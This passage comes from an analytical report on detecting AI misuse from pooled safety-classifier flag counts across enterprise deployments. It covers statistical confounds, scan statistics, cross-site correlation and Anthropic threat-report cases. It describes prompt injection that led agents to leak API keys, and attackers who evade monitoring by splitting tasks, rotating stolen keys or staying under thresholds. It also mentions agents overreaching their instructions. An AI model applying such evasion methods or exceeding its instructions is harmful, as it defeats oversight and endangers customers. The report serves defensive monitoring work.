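If the old model would also have produced 3,016 flags under the new classifier, the classifier explains the whole rise. If it would have produced 2,016, the rise depends on the new model. But the new model might also have produced only 2,016 flags under the old classifier. This would happen if the new classifier detected a kind of attack that only the new model could carry out. Neither change would then have raised the count on its own, an effect statisticians call an interaction.

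The rise of 1,000 is therefore the sum of a classifier effect, a model effect and an interaction between them. The provider knows only the sum, so the separate effects are not identified, in the statistical sense. With more customers or a longer wait, the provider could measure the 3,016 more precisely but still could not separate the effects.

A bridging period, in which the new classifier runs on the old model's traffic before the release, would fill in the top-right cell. If the classifier raises 2,916 flags a day on that traffic, only the remaining 100 a day came with the new model. A provider that skipped this step could run the classifier on stored sessions later. However, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards doesn't cover Claude Opus models, so it would have no stored sessions from a customer who had previously used one.

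The bottom-left cell is harder to fill safely, because it means releasing a more dangerous model with only the old classifier to block misuse. Instead, the new classifier could do the blocking while the old one scores the same traffic without blocking anything. But people reword their requests or give up when they are blocked, so the old classifier's flag count would differ from its count if it were running alone.

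Even a complete table would only separate the new model's effect on flags from the classifier's. The 100 extra flags could still come from attackers, curious employees, penetration testers, changes in what the model refuses, or overreaching agents.

### The Fable 5 release

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a new set of classifiers. When they detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities into a competing model, an older model answers instead. The older model at launch was Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported that this fallback happened in less than 5% of sessions on average.

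At a rate close to that limit, the 200 deployments would have almost 100,000 fallbacks a day. If the provider counted each one as a flag, its total would be about 50 times higher than before. Changes in what Anthropic blocked could explain the rise, though a reader of the counts might attribute it to more misuse. Anthropic had chosen to block almost all biology queries, as it explained in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it had also made what it calls the safety margin much larger than at any earlier launch. This margin is a band of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block to avoid missing harmful ones.

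A fallback count measures attempts, because Opus 4.8 answered the requests that the classifiers caught and those users never received Fable 5's help with them. Any misuse that Fable 5 enabled would mostly have been in requests that the classifiers missed, and a later scan of the logs would have to find it.

Outside testers also had trouble separating the model from its safeguards. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports results from Agents' Last Exam, a test for AI agents. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 answered itself and 17.6% on tasks where the safeguards diverted responses to Opus 4.8. The diverted tasks covered different subjects and may have been harder, so the difference doesn't measure how much better Fable 5 is than Opus 4.8.

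Anthropic then changed the classifiers twice while the model stayed the same. It suspended Fable 5 on 12 June, after US export controls barred foreign nationals from using it, and restored it on 1 July with a new cyber classifier. The classifier blocked a technique that Amazon researchers had used to get past the safeguards, but it also flagged more harmless coding and debugging. On 7 August, Anthropic retrained the biology classifier, which cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. A cut of that size would have reduced a pool's biology flags from 1,000 a day to about 150, even if users' requests had stayed the same.

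When Fable 5.1 replaced Fable 5 on 1 September, the cyber safeguards again changed at the same time as the model, but Anthropic describes the biology safeguards as the same. If that means the classifiers and thresholds were identical, comparing biology flags before and after that date would come closer to isolating the model's effect than any comparison around the June launch.

### Evidence from counts alone

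The best comparison is between sites that changed the model but kept the classifier and sites that changed neither. This is possible when installation is staggered, or when customers run models on their own hardware and choose when to replace them. Suppose 100 deployments get the new model and go from 1,008 flags a day to 1,260, while the other 100 stay at 1,008. A classifier update or an event that affected every customer can't explain the difference. If the classifier is a probe, though, the new model may have shifted its scores and caused the difference.

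More legitimate technical work can easily explain the rise, though. With the false-positive rates from the earlier example of office and technical work, the share of technical work at the upgraded sites would only have to grow from 5% to about 7.5% to account for all 252 extra flags. Misuse would have to grow from ten sessions a day at those sites to about 325 to produce the same increase.

A rise in flags is more likely to reflect the new model's capabilities if it is confined to one category than if it occurs in all of them. If the new model is much better at hacking but no better at writing fraudulent emails, cyber flags should increase more than fraud flags. But the same improvement will attract penetration testers, whose legitimate work may also be flagged. Flags may also become more severe because the new model answers the same questions in more detail.

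Changes in the share of high-severity flags are especially easy to misread. Suppose a pool has 1,000 low-severity and 200 high-severity flags a day, and a classifier update removes 600 of the low-severity ones. The high-severity share doubles from 17% to 33%, though the number of high-severity flags is still 200. The provider should look at the number of flags in each group as well as the share.

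It also helps to separate flags on what users type from flags on what the model writes. If requests for working malware stay at 100 a day while flagged answers double from 10 to 20, the new model may have gained the ability to write it. But flagged answers would also double if both models could write it and the old one refused 90 of the requests while the new one refused 80. Overreaching agents also raise flags on outputs, even though the user's request was harmless. Where a classifier blocks requests before the new model answers, as with Fable 5, that model produces no output to flag.

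Most of the extra flags caused by curiosity about a new model should disappear with time. If a release brings 300 extra flags a day and the number halves each week, only about 19 a day remain after four weeks. Fable 5 was available for only three days before its suspension, so flags from its first weeks would not have shown whether a rise would last. When it returned, a new public programme invited researchers to submit ways around its cyber safeguards, which could have started another round of testing. A rise caused by a new model's greater capability can also fade from the counts if attackers learn to avoid the classifier.

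The table compares what each cause would probably do to the counts.

| Cause | Rise only at upgraded sites | Rise mainly in one category | More flags on outputs than on inputs | Rise lasts for months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability-driven shift | Yes | Usually | Usually | Usually |
| Curiosity and testing | Yes | Often | Rarely | Rarely |
| More legitimate sensitive work | Yes | Usually | Possibly | Yes |
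| Fewer refusals | Yes | Possibly | Yes | Yes |
| Agents exceeding instructions | Yes | Usually | Yes | Yes |

Only curiosity and testing look clearly different from a capability-driven shift, so a provider that found all four patterns would still have to determine which of the other causes explained the rise in flags.

### What the threat reports relied on

Providers have published their own judgements about whether AI gives attackers new abilities. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a novice who began with a simple script generator and, with Claude's help, ended up with a full program for building malware that security software would miss. Anthropic had not confirmed that anyone used it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (August 2025) describes a criminal with only basic coding skills who was selling AI-generated ransomware.

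OpenAI (2025) was more sceptical in October. It found no evidence that attackers were using new tactics or that its models had given them novel offensive capabilities. It said attackers were adding AI to their existing methods to work faster.

These accounts are compatible. A novice who can now write a familiar kind of malware has gained an ability, even though security experts have seen the malware before. But to show that a new model's capabilities caused a shift in misuse, the companies would also need evidence that an earlier model could not have helped the novice as much, and none of these accounts includes that comparison.

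Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, come closest to measuring a trend. They studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The share they rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half to 56% in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. They also included only accounts with enough detail to classify, so a change in which accounts had that detail could have affected the trend.

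Anthropic rated each account by summarising its activity with Claude, matching the summary to a standard catalogue of attack techniques, and scoring the user's threat profile, the model's contribution and the possible harm. Counting techniques alone would have shown much less, because the most common techniques hardly changed and the median account used 16 in both halves. One espionage group received the maximum score of 100 but used 30 techniques, about as many as each of dozens of medium-risk accounts. It stood out because its AI agents linked the stages of an attack with little human help.

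By September 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) was describing break-ins that took two to three hours and individuals who handled dozens of victims at once, but it found that none of the cyber operations depended on an entirely novel technique. New models alone cannot explain the acceleration, because several groups used publicly available software that organises AI agents into an attack team. With that software, someone may get much more out of an unchanged model.

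All these operations used Claude Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, which it attributes to their safeguards. Fable 5 had been back on general release for only two months, and some misuse may have gone undetected. Still, Fable 5 had unusually broad classifiers and no confirmed cyber case in the report, so a high fallback rate does not reliably show how much harm people are doing with a model.

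Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* explains that the company's detection tools or outside partners first identify a concern, and investigators then review the activity to understand what the person was doing. OpenAI's conclusion about tactics also required knowing what its users were trying to do. When the customer holds the content, a provider can still notice a concern but depends on the customer to review the activity.

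A single provider's trend can also mislead when attackers switch providers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers sometimes use different AI models for different steps of an operation. If a new model is better at one of those steps, its provider may see more misuse only because attackers have moved that step from a competitor's model.

### When a rise justifies an investigation

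The provider should take the counts seriously even before it can prove a cause. Suppose cyber flags triple from 300 to 900 a day at the 100 upgraded deployments and stay there for eight weeks. The classifier has not changed, other categories are flat, and cyber flags at the remaining sites are still about 300 a day. Neither chance nor general growth in use can explain a difference of 600, and users' curiosity about the new model would probably have faded within eight weeks.

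The provider can check the remaining explanations. If five security firms produced nearly all the extra flags, it can ask them whether they have moved their testing to the new model. If the rise is spread across 80 banks and hospitals, an increase in penetration testing is a less likely explanation, and the provider has good reason to ask those customers to read some of the flagged sessions. It can also give both models the same harmful requests to see whether the new one refuses fewer, which requires no customer data.

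Asking these questions takes little effort, so the provider doesn't need as much proof as it would want before banning a customer or withdrawing a model. It could also ask them within weeks, whereas Anthropic's September report covered cases going back to the previous December.

A flat flag count is much weaker evidence that a new model is safe. Suppose the model enabled ten more people a day across the 200 deployments to attempt something far more harmful than before. With 80% sensitivity, the classifier would add eight flags to the usual 2,016.

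## Detecting one campaign across many deployments

A campaign is misuse at several deployments by the same author or with the same tool. The ten extra attempts a day in the earlier example could come from ten strangers or from one group using ten companies' accounts. If one group is responsible, a provider that discovers it at one company can warn the other nine.

The number of organisations an attacker targets can be very different from the number of deployments they use. An attacker can break into 50 banks using a single AI account. All the flags then come from that account, and the banks' own deployments may raise none. A campaign appears in flags pooled across customers only if the attacker works through those customers' deployments.

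### How one attacker reaches many deployments

The easiest way for an attacker to gain access is with a stolen API key, a string of characters that identifies a customer's software to the provider. Anyone who copies the key can send requests in the customer's name and at its expense. According to Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, criminals constantly search public code, mobile apps and websites for keys that companies have exposed by accident. One French-speaking hacktivist, who attacked European political parties and media in spring 2026, ran his operation for a month entirely on stolen keys. His software switched among the keys, mixing his requests with those of their owners.

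A stolen key is no use against a model that accepts connections only from inside a bank's network. But the bank may have bought a document-review program that sends requests to that model, and hundreds of other companies may use the same program. An attacker who compromised the program's maker could send his own requests to every customer's model. Anthropic describes a criminal group that stole data this way, by breaking into one software company and extracting data belonging to about 200 of its customers.

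The attacker can also use prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that AI agents read, such as a web page, an invoice or a code library. A Russian-speaking criminal used it to get an AI vendor's automated testing system to reveal the vendor's keys for several AI providers. In a later campaign from the same infrastructure, the attacker targeted roughly 30 AI companies in about four days, repeating one successful method with small changes. If a poisoned file reached agents at 50 customers, the agents at all 50 might try to open a forbidden database within hours, though no employee had done anything wrong. Even a disconnected machine is vulnerable if someone loads the file onto it.

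### Common causes without a common author

Flags can also rise at many sites at once without a campaign. A software update may change how often an assistant offers to run security checks. An industry group may hold a cyber exercise. If 50 banks take part and each raises four extra flags, the counts will look the same as those from a campaign that adds four flags at each bank.

A jailbreak posted online is a borderline case. Hundreds of people may paste in the same prompt, so it could count as a common tool. But if they have nothing else in common, and many are just curious employees, it makes more sense to treat the jailbreak as a common cause that no one is coordinating. In that case there is no group to find, so the provider should fix the weakness in the model.

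### Spread thinly or concentrated

If each of 200 deployments averages about ten flags a day, the standard deviation is about 3.2 for a single site's daily count and about 45 for the pooled count. A campaign that adds four flags a day at each of 50 sites would go unnoticed at each site but would raise the pooled count by 200 a day. If an attacker instead adds 40 flags at one site, that site's security team will notice immediately, while the pooled count will hardly change.

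| | Four extra flags at each of 50 sites | Forty extra flags at one site |
|---|---|---|
| Rise at an affected site | 1.3 standard deviations | 12.6 standard deviations |
| Extra flags in the pool | 200 | 40 |
| Rise in the pool | 4.5 standard deviations | 0.9 standard deviations |

The provider therefore has to watch both each customer's flag rate and the pooled rate. An attacker with 50 stolen keys might raise 200 flags a day. If he sends all his work through one key, he will be obvious at that customer. Rotating among the keys would hide him at every customer, but the pooled rate would rise just as much.

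The attacker can avoid both kinds of alarm for a while by generating fewer flags at each site. Four extra flags a day at each of 20 sites raise the pooled daily count by only 1.8 standard deviations, so the cumulative increase takes about three days to reach three standard deviations. With one extra flag a day at each site, it would take about 45 days.

These figures assume that flag counts vary independently across sites. If news events move all customers' flags together by 5%, as in the earlier example, the 200 extra flags are only 1.8 standard deviations. The provider can recover some of the lost evidence by comparing sites with each other. A news event that raises the pooled count by 10% should add about one flag at every site, whereas the campaign adds four at 50 sites and none at the other 150. The variance of the counts across sites would be about 14 with the campaign, compared with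 11 with the news event. After one day, that difference is 2.7 standard deviations. If the same 50 sites remain affected for five days, the difference exceeds 13 standard deviations.

This comparison requires an accurate baseline for every site. It also can't rule out a harmless event that affects only some customers, such as the banks' exercise.

### Scan statistics

A scan statistic is a systematic search for the group of sites and the period in which flags are most unusually high. Epidemiologists use the method to look for clusters of disease on a map. The provider first lists groups that a campaign might plausibly hit together, such as all hospitals, all customers in Germany or everyone who uses a particular document-review program. For each group, and for each recent period of one to seven days, it compares the observed number of flags, C, with the baseline, E. One common score is:

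score = C × ln(C ÷ E) − (C − E)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the score is zero if C is no higher than E. The score measures how much better a raised flag rate fits the count than the baseline does. The scan statistic is the highest score in the search.

If the 50 affected sites are all the hospitals in the pool, the provider expects about 500 flags from them and gets 700, for a score of about 36. The whole pool produces 2,200 flags where the provider expects 2,000, for a score of about 10. The rise is 8.9 standard deviations among the hospitals and 4.5 in the whole pool. If the campaign had hit 50 unrelated companies, no group on the list would match the affected sites so well, and the gain over testing the whole pool would be much smaller.

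Searching many groups of deployments creates the same risk of false alarms as testing every site separately, so the provider simulates perhaps 999 ordinary days, runs the identical search on each one and records the highest score. If the real day's score is higher than all of them, chance would produce such a score only about once in 1,000 days. The simulated days have to include weekday patterns and the rises and falls that deployments share, or the real day will look more unusual than it is.

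The provider must also choose its groups before it looks at the day's counts. On an ordinary day, the 50 sites with the highest counts each have about four more flags than usual by chance. That adds up to about 200 extra flags, as many as the campaign adds. An analyst who picked out those sites and then tested them would appear to find a campaign every day, whether or not one existed.

The provider may not be able to make the most useful grouping. It probably knows from its contracts which customers are hospitals, but it may not know which of them bought the same scheduling program.

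### Correlation between sites

Correlation can find related sites without a list of groups. Every day, the provider calculates each site's deviation from its own baseline:

deviation = (observed flags − expected flags) ÷ √expected flags

It then checks whether two sites' deviations tend to rise and fall on the same days. A correlation of 1 means they rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

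Suppose the attacker works on a random half of all days and adds an average of four flags at each of the 50 sites on those days. The daily flag counts at any two affected sites would then have a correlation of about 0.25. With 30 days of data, that isn't enough to single out a pair, because chance correlations between unrelated sites have a standard deviation of about 0.18. The 200 sites also form 19,900 pairs, and about 27 of those would exceed three standard deviations by chance. But if the provider finds a cluster of 50 sites whose 1,225 pairs have an average correlation of 0.25, and almost no correlation among the remaining sites, something probably connects the sites in the cluster.

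An attacker who adds the same four flags every day would leave no such trace, because the counts would be higher without moving together. Same-day correlation can also miss an attacker who goes from one customer to the next. The criminal who attacked roughly 30 AI companies in four days would have reached seven or eight a day. To find a sequence like that, the provider would have to compare each site's counts with other sites' counts from one, two or three days later, which multiplies the number of tests.

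### Finer timing and categories

Daily totals hide much of the evidence that a coordinated attack leaves. Suppose a poisoned file reaches agents at 20 sites at once, and each site raises one flag within the same ten minutes. Those 20 extra flags are less than half a standard deviation of the daily total. But if flags normally arrive evenly around the clock, the pool averages about 14 every ten minutes. The attack would raise that count to 34, which is more than five standard deviations above average and would occur by chance only about once every four or five years. Real flags cluster in working hours, so the provider would need a separate baseline for each time of day.

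The provider also needs to know when the session happened. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards scans stored records after the fact. If it scanned all customers on the same schedule and stamped each alert with the scan time, unrelated flags would appear simultaneous.

Categories help even more when a campaign stays within one of them. If flags divide evenly among ten categories, each has about 200 a day across the pool, and 200 extra flags in one category are a rise of 14 standard deviations. The number of sites with many flags in that category also helps reveal the campaign. On an ordinary day, fewer than one of the 200 sites, on average, would have five or more, but during the campaign about 28 of the 50 affected sites would.

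But an operation that includes scanning networks, writing malware and sorting stolen documents may produce flags in several categories. The provider then loses much of this advantage, especially if the classifier assigns similar sessions to different categories at different sites.

### What synchrony leaves open

Even a perfectly synchronised rise across sites shows only that the rise probably has a common cause. It does not show that there is an author, or identify one. For example, the exercise at 50 banks would pass every test above.

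The provider can rule out some harmless explanations without reading customers' prompts. Version labels may show that all the affected sites installed the same update. If a jailbreak is circulating online, the provider will probably find it in the consumer chats it is allowed to read. It can ask two or three of the banks whether they held an exercise. If none of these explains the rise, a campaign becomes more likely, though the provider still doesn't know who is behind it.

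Similar methods are also weak evidence of a common author. Several of the groups in Anthropic's September report used the publicly available attack software PentAGI or programs derived from it, yet Anthropic found no connection between its case studies. Unrelated criminals who run the same program may produce the same kinds of flags in the same order. By the definition above, their misuse would count as one campaign because they share a tool. Grouping them this way would help a provider block the tool, but it would mislead police looking for a culprit.

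### How Anthropic traced three operations

Anthropic has described three large operations in enough detail to show which data its investigators had. Content means what users and the model wrote. Account metadata includes payment methods and network addresses. Counts are totals a provider can calculate without reading any text.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a September 2025 campaign by a group that the company considers Chinese state-sponsored. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against roughly 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. The operators pretended to work for legitimate security firms and divided the attack into small technical tasks that each seemed legitimate in isolation. Misuse divided this way may raise no flags.

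Eventually, "the sustained nature of the attack triggered detection", though Anthropic doesn't say which signal its systems detected. Anthropic then spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it found them. Counts were useful at this stage. At its peak, the group sent thousands of requests, several a second, and far more data went into the model than text came out. From the pace and pattern of activity, Anthropic concluded that the AI was doing 80% to 90% of the tactical work without human help.

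However, these were counts of requests, which a provider that receives only flags might not have. The counts alone would not have shown what the group was doing, because a real security firm running automated tests could also send several requests a second. Investigators needed to know what the requests were for before they could discover that the group's security firm was fictitious and work out which organisations to warn.

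Account metadata mattered much more in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Distillation means training one model on another's answers. Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages about 700 exchanges per account, which is not unusual for a busy programmer. According to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*, three US government agencies have since made a similar accusation against Chinese AI companies in general.

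Anthropic linked the accounts through network addresses, details attached to requests, and signs of shared infrastructure. In some cases, other companies had seen the same people on their own platforms. The accounts it attributed to DeepSeek also had shared payment methods and coordinated timing. Prompt content helped link accounts too, because variations of the same prompt arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts. Counts alone would have shown some of the evidence, such as MiniMax redirecting nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. But many legitimate customers also switch quickly, so that shift is convincing only once other evidence has tied the accounts together.

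Metadata can link the wrong people too. One reseller network managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests. In its September report, Anthropic found that some accounts it had attributed to Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. A shared payment method may therefore lead investigators to a reseller rather than a single author.

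The September report also describes the operation against roughly 50 organisations. Anthropic believes the Chinese-speaking operators lived in Changsha, and it identified two of them as undergraduates. A lead AI agent divided work among many others, and the group saved target lists, stolen passwords and instructions so that later sessions could continue from earlier ones. Separate lines of work included break-ins, malware, surveillance of foreign governments' networks and a search for flaws in security products.

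Anthropic doesn't explain what first exposed this group. Most of the details it published, such as the saved passwords and instructions, are the kind that come from content. Abdullahi reports that Anthropic pointed to the operation when it launched Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. The operation is a good argument for examining an account's sessions together over time, but it gives little support for pooling flags across customers. The 50 organisations were targets, and nothing in Anthropic's description suggests that the group worked through their Claude deployments, so flag counts from all 50 might have stayed flat throughout.

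| Operation | Counts | Account metadata | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage against about 30 organisations | Requests per second; data in compared with text out | Accounts banned over ten days, but links not described | False claims to be security firms; targets; stolen data |
| Model copying through about 24,000 accounts | Over 16 million exchanges; sudden switch to a new model | Network addresses, payment methods, request details | Near-identical prompts aimed at a few abilities |
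| Operation against about 50 organisations | No total published | Accounts banned, but links not described | Target lists, saved passwords, work on exploits |

Anthropic doesn't credit pooled flag counts with exposing any of the three. In another case, it found a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from outside researchers who were already tracking it.

The hacktivist with the stolen keys is closer to what pooling is meant to catch, because his requests ran through other customers' accounts. He targeted 42 organisations and broke into at least 14. Anthropic hasn't published how many flags he raised under each key, which would show whether a pooled count could have found him.

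### Linking sites by protected identifiers

Identifiers such as network addresses can link activity across sites even when flag counts can't. A provider that serves requests itself normally sees some of these identifiers, even if it keeps no prompts, because it has to check each API key and return the response to an address. If requests using 12 customers' keys suddenly come from one address, the provider can notice without asking those customers for anything. It can't see these identifiers when the model runs on customers' own hardware, and it may also lack them when customers reach the model through Amazon or Google.

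In those cases, customers could attach an identifier, such as an internet address, to each flag in a protected form. The simplest protection is a hash, a code calculated from the address. Two sites that record the same address produce the same hash, so the provider can match them without receiving the address itself. But the most common type of internet address has only about 4.3 billion possible values, so the provider could hash them all in minutes and find the address that matches.

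A keyed hash prevents this by mixing a secret number into the calculation. All the sites must use the same secret or their codes won't match, and if one of 200 companies leaks it, everyone's addresses are exposed. An independent body, perhaps an industry security group, could hold the secret instead. With a technique called an oblivious pseudorandom function, it can calculate the codes without seeing the addresses. Changing the secret every month would stop the provider from following an address for years, but it would also make it harder to connect a campaign's activity before and after each change.

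A match can reveal a connection between two customers even if nobody ever decodes the address. Suppose the provider sees the same code at a bank and a manufacturer every evening for three weeks. An attacker may be inside both companies, or the companies may have hired the same consultant or be planning an unannounced merger. Customers are likely to object to the provider learning this. Cognition, a company that sells AI software engineers, praised Enterprise Frontier Safeguards in Anthropic's announcement because "customer data and identities never leave our side".

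Many matches would also be meaningless. If 2% of flagged sessions pass through the same commercial privacy service, about 40 flags a day will share an address but have no other connection. A careful attacker can also use a different address at each site. Inside a bank's network, the address may belong to whichever office computer the attacker has taken over, so it will match nothing elsewhere. The server that receives the stolen data would be a better link, but its name appears in the content, so software at the customer's site would have to find it and convert it into a code.

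A provider could limit disclosure by agreeing to see a code only when at least five sites have reported it. Cryptographic schemes can enforce this rule, so that the provider couldn't look at rarer codes. Most codes from ordinary work would stay hidden, but so would any campaign at four sites or fewer.

The current designs don't appear to include any of this. OpenAI lists attackers who coordinate across accounts among its reasons for Private Safety Processing, but the category and severity of two customers' alerts aren't enough to tell whether the alerts have the same source. The customers would have to voluntarily share more information.

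When a provider already knows about a campaign, it can give information to customers instead of collecting it from them. Anthropic's September report lists network addresses and website names that attackers used. A bank can search its own records for them without disclosing anything, and the provider learns of a match only if the bank decides to report it.

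## Why counts alone rarely reveal new kinds of misuse

A bank can search its records for an attacker's network addresses only after someone has discovered the attack. Providers would also like pooled flags to warn them of undiscovered attacks. Misuse is novel if the classifier's categories and training examples do not cover it, so novelty depends on the classifier version. Even an old fraud is novel if the classifier's developers never thought of it, and a new attack stops being novel once the provider has trained a version on examples of it.

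### New methods, new harms and new settings

Misuse can be a new way of causing a known harm. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group that had AI agents check whether security products were detecting its malware. If a product caught it, the agents kept rebuilding the malware until none did. Spies have long used malware, but having AI agents keep it undetected is new.

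A harm can also fall outside every category. When a company copies a model through distillation, many of the requests are ordinary coding or reasoning problems. A classifier that covers only cyberattacks, fraud and weapons has no category for them, however many there are. Anthropic reports that one such operation, which it attributes to Alibaba, peaked at nearly three million exchanges a day. Anthropic has built separate classifiers for this kind of copying.

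Finally, a known harm can appear in a new setting. In October 2024, Anthropic released a model that could operate a computer desktop. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) explains that tests before the launch showed the tool could help people produce and distribute more spam, which was already a familiar problem. The company developed new detection methods before releasing the tool.

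Counts work best for detecting a known harm in a new setting, because the classifier may recognise the harm and the provider knows which deployment each flag came from. If fraud flags at 20 hospitals rise from almost none to 30 a day, the provider can see that something resembling fraud has reached hospitals. But if fraudsters at existing customers switch from a chat window to an agent that controls a desktop, their flags will look the same as before unless each flag records which tool the model used.

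### The argument, premise by premise

The case against finding novel misuse in counts has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A flag is the output of a fixed classifier, which can only assign a session to one of its existing categories or leave it unflagged.
2. The classifier therefore either misses a session of novel misuse or files it under an old category.
3. A count adds up the flags in a category and discards any differences between them.
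4. So the provider cannot learn from counts what is new.

The first premise holds until the provider updates the classifier. An update can add a category for the new misuse, but only after somebody has discovered it. The second premise follows from the first.

The third premise depends on how detailed the categories are. With ten categories and three levels of severity, a provider can distinguish 30 kinds of flag, and with hundreds of categories it could distinguish many more. But people still have to write the categories in advance. Guru and colleagues recorded 13,873 observations of malicious activity in the accounts they studied, covering 482 techniques. Every observation fitted the existing catalogue, but the catalogue had no entry for what made the most dangerous attackers different, such as an AI agent choosing its next step inside a network without human direction. The researchers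 also included only accounts with enough detail to match to the catalogue, which made a complete fit more likely.

The table shows two days at the 200 deployments from the earlier examples. On the second day, 200 sessions use a new technique, and there happen to be 200 fewer ordinary false alarms than on the first day.

| | First day | Second day |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary false alarms | 2,000 | 1,800 |
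| Known kinds of misuse | 16 | 16 |
| New technique | 0 | 200 |
| Total flags | 2,016 | 2,016 |

Real misuse has risen from 0.8% of flags to nearly 11%, but the total is the same. If sessions were independent, false alarms would almost never drop by 200 by chance. With the 5% swings that customers share in the earlier example, a drop that large would happen about one day in 30. A drop that exactly offsets the rise in misuse is unlikely. But even if false alarms had stayed at 2,000, and the provider had received 2,216 flags and might have noticed the rise, it couldn't have distinguished the new technique from 200 extra questions about a newly discovered software flaw.

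A technique that the classifier misses can even lower the count. Suppose the usual 20 misuse sessions a day come from four attackers who each try a request five times. The classifier flags and blocks the first four attempts but misses the fifth, so the provider receives 16 flags. The attackers then find a technique that works on the first try and raises no flag. Misuse falls to four sessions a day and the pooled count falls by 16, though all four attackers still get what they want.

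### Could the classifier report more?

A provider could add an "other" category for sessions that look harmful but fit none of its fixed categories. Suppose this category normally receives 20 flags a day, and 40 of the 200 sessions with the new technique land in it. Its count triples, a rise of about nine standard deviations. The rise shows that something has changed, but it could come from several unrelated new kinds of misuse or from a new kind of false alarm. The category would also miss requests that look like ordinary coding problems, because the classifier has to flag a session as harmful before it can label it "other".

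The classifier's scores contain more information than its yes-or-no decisions. Suppose deployments report how many flagged sessions fall into each of ten score bands, and each band normally holds about 202. If the 200 new sessions use similar wording, they may all fall into one band. On the second day, that band would hold about 382 flags and the others about 182 each. A count of 382 is nearly 13 standard deviations above normal, so the provider would notice a change that didn't show up in the total. Reporting scores just below the threshold could also reveal a technique whose sessions score slightly too low to be flagged.

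But a harmless template, such as a bank's new form for reporting suspicious emails, could produce the same cluster. If the classifier is a probe, replacing the language model can shift all the scores at once. A technique that scores as low as an everyday email would go unnoticed among nearly two million unflagged sessions.

Providers could also look for unusual combinations of categories. With ten categories, there are 45 pairs to check. If sessions flagged for both biology and hacking usually appear once a month, but 12 appear in one day, someone should investigate. The sessions might come from an attack on a laboratory, or from a security firm that the laboratory hired.

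Evidence from Guru and colleagues suggests that the number of techniques an account uses is a poor warning sign. Its correlation with the account's risk score was only 0.27, and several low-risk accounts used more techniques than the espionage group with the maximum score. Moving between computers inside a victim's network was a more informative sign. The 54 accounts that used Claude to do this had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. A provider could now watch for that activity, but Guru and colleagues discovered its importance from summaries of what each account had done.

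A general anomaly detector flags sessions that differ from earlier ones, whether or not they are harmful. Anthropic does something similar when it compares sudden spikes in an account's activity with typical use. Counting anomalies across customers is harder. If the detector always flags the most unusual 0.1% of sessions, it will flag 2,000 every day, whatever people are doing. If it instead uses a fixed threshold, the count can rise, but it will also rise when a bank gives 5,000 employees a new contract-drafting tool. An attacker who divides an operation into ordinary programming tasks may not look unusual.

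All these additions weaken the third premise, because they let the provider distinguish some flags within a category. The provider could learn, for example, that something changed on Tuesday at 40 manufacturers. But someone still needs to see an example of the technique to identify it and train a classifier to block it.

### Finding patterns without naming them first

Anthropic's Clio (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) was an early system for finding unexpected uses in the text of conversations, without anyone having to decide beforehand which kinds of misuse to look for. A language model summarises each conversation and leaves out private details. Another model converts each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a standard clustering algorithm groups summaries with similar numbers. A language model then gives each group a title and arranges the groups in a hierarchy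 that analysts can browse.

In a test with 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics, Clio recovered the right categories with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49. At that price, analysing all two million daily sessions from the 200 deployments would cost just under $1,000 a day.

Even a perfect classifier of single conversations would have missed one of the abuses that Anthropic found with Clio. Many accounts were asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but they formed a suspiciously large group, so Anthropic investigated the accounts, concluded that they were working together, and removed them. Anthropic also found a network of accounts that used the same elaborate prompt to obtain sexually explicit role-play. A search for matching text would have missed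 some forms of the abuse, but Clio grouped the conversations by meaning.

In October 2024, Anthropic released a model that could operate a computer. It then ran Clio on a large sample of conversations in which Claude did so, and used the results to refine its safeguards and act against some accounts. It also used Clio before that year's US elections, when most of the election-related activity Anthropic removed was routine campaign work that its rules prohibited.

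Tamkin and colleagues also compared the safety classifiers' flag rate in each group of conversations with a second model's rating of how concerning the conversations were. The two measures had a correlation of 0.71. Where they disagreed, the researchers found that the classifiers had often missed translations of sexually explicit text and had wrongly flagged advice on job applications and combat statistics for *Dungeons & Dragons* monsters. The second model could also be wrong, but Anthropic could use the disagreements to choose which conversations to examine. A provider with only the total number of flags would not have known about the missed translations and would have counted the harmless conversations as misuse.

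These discoveries required more access than customers who keep their own content are likely to allow. Clio normally discards groups with too few conversations or accounts, for example fewer than 50 conversations, according to *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of Clio's privacy protections. For safety investigations, Anthropic turns this filter off, links results to individual accounts and lets a few authorised staff read flagged conversations. It excludes certain accounts, including trusted organisations with zero-retention agreements.

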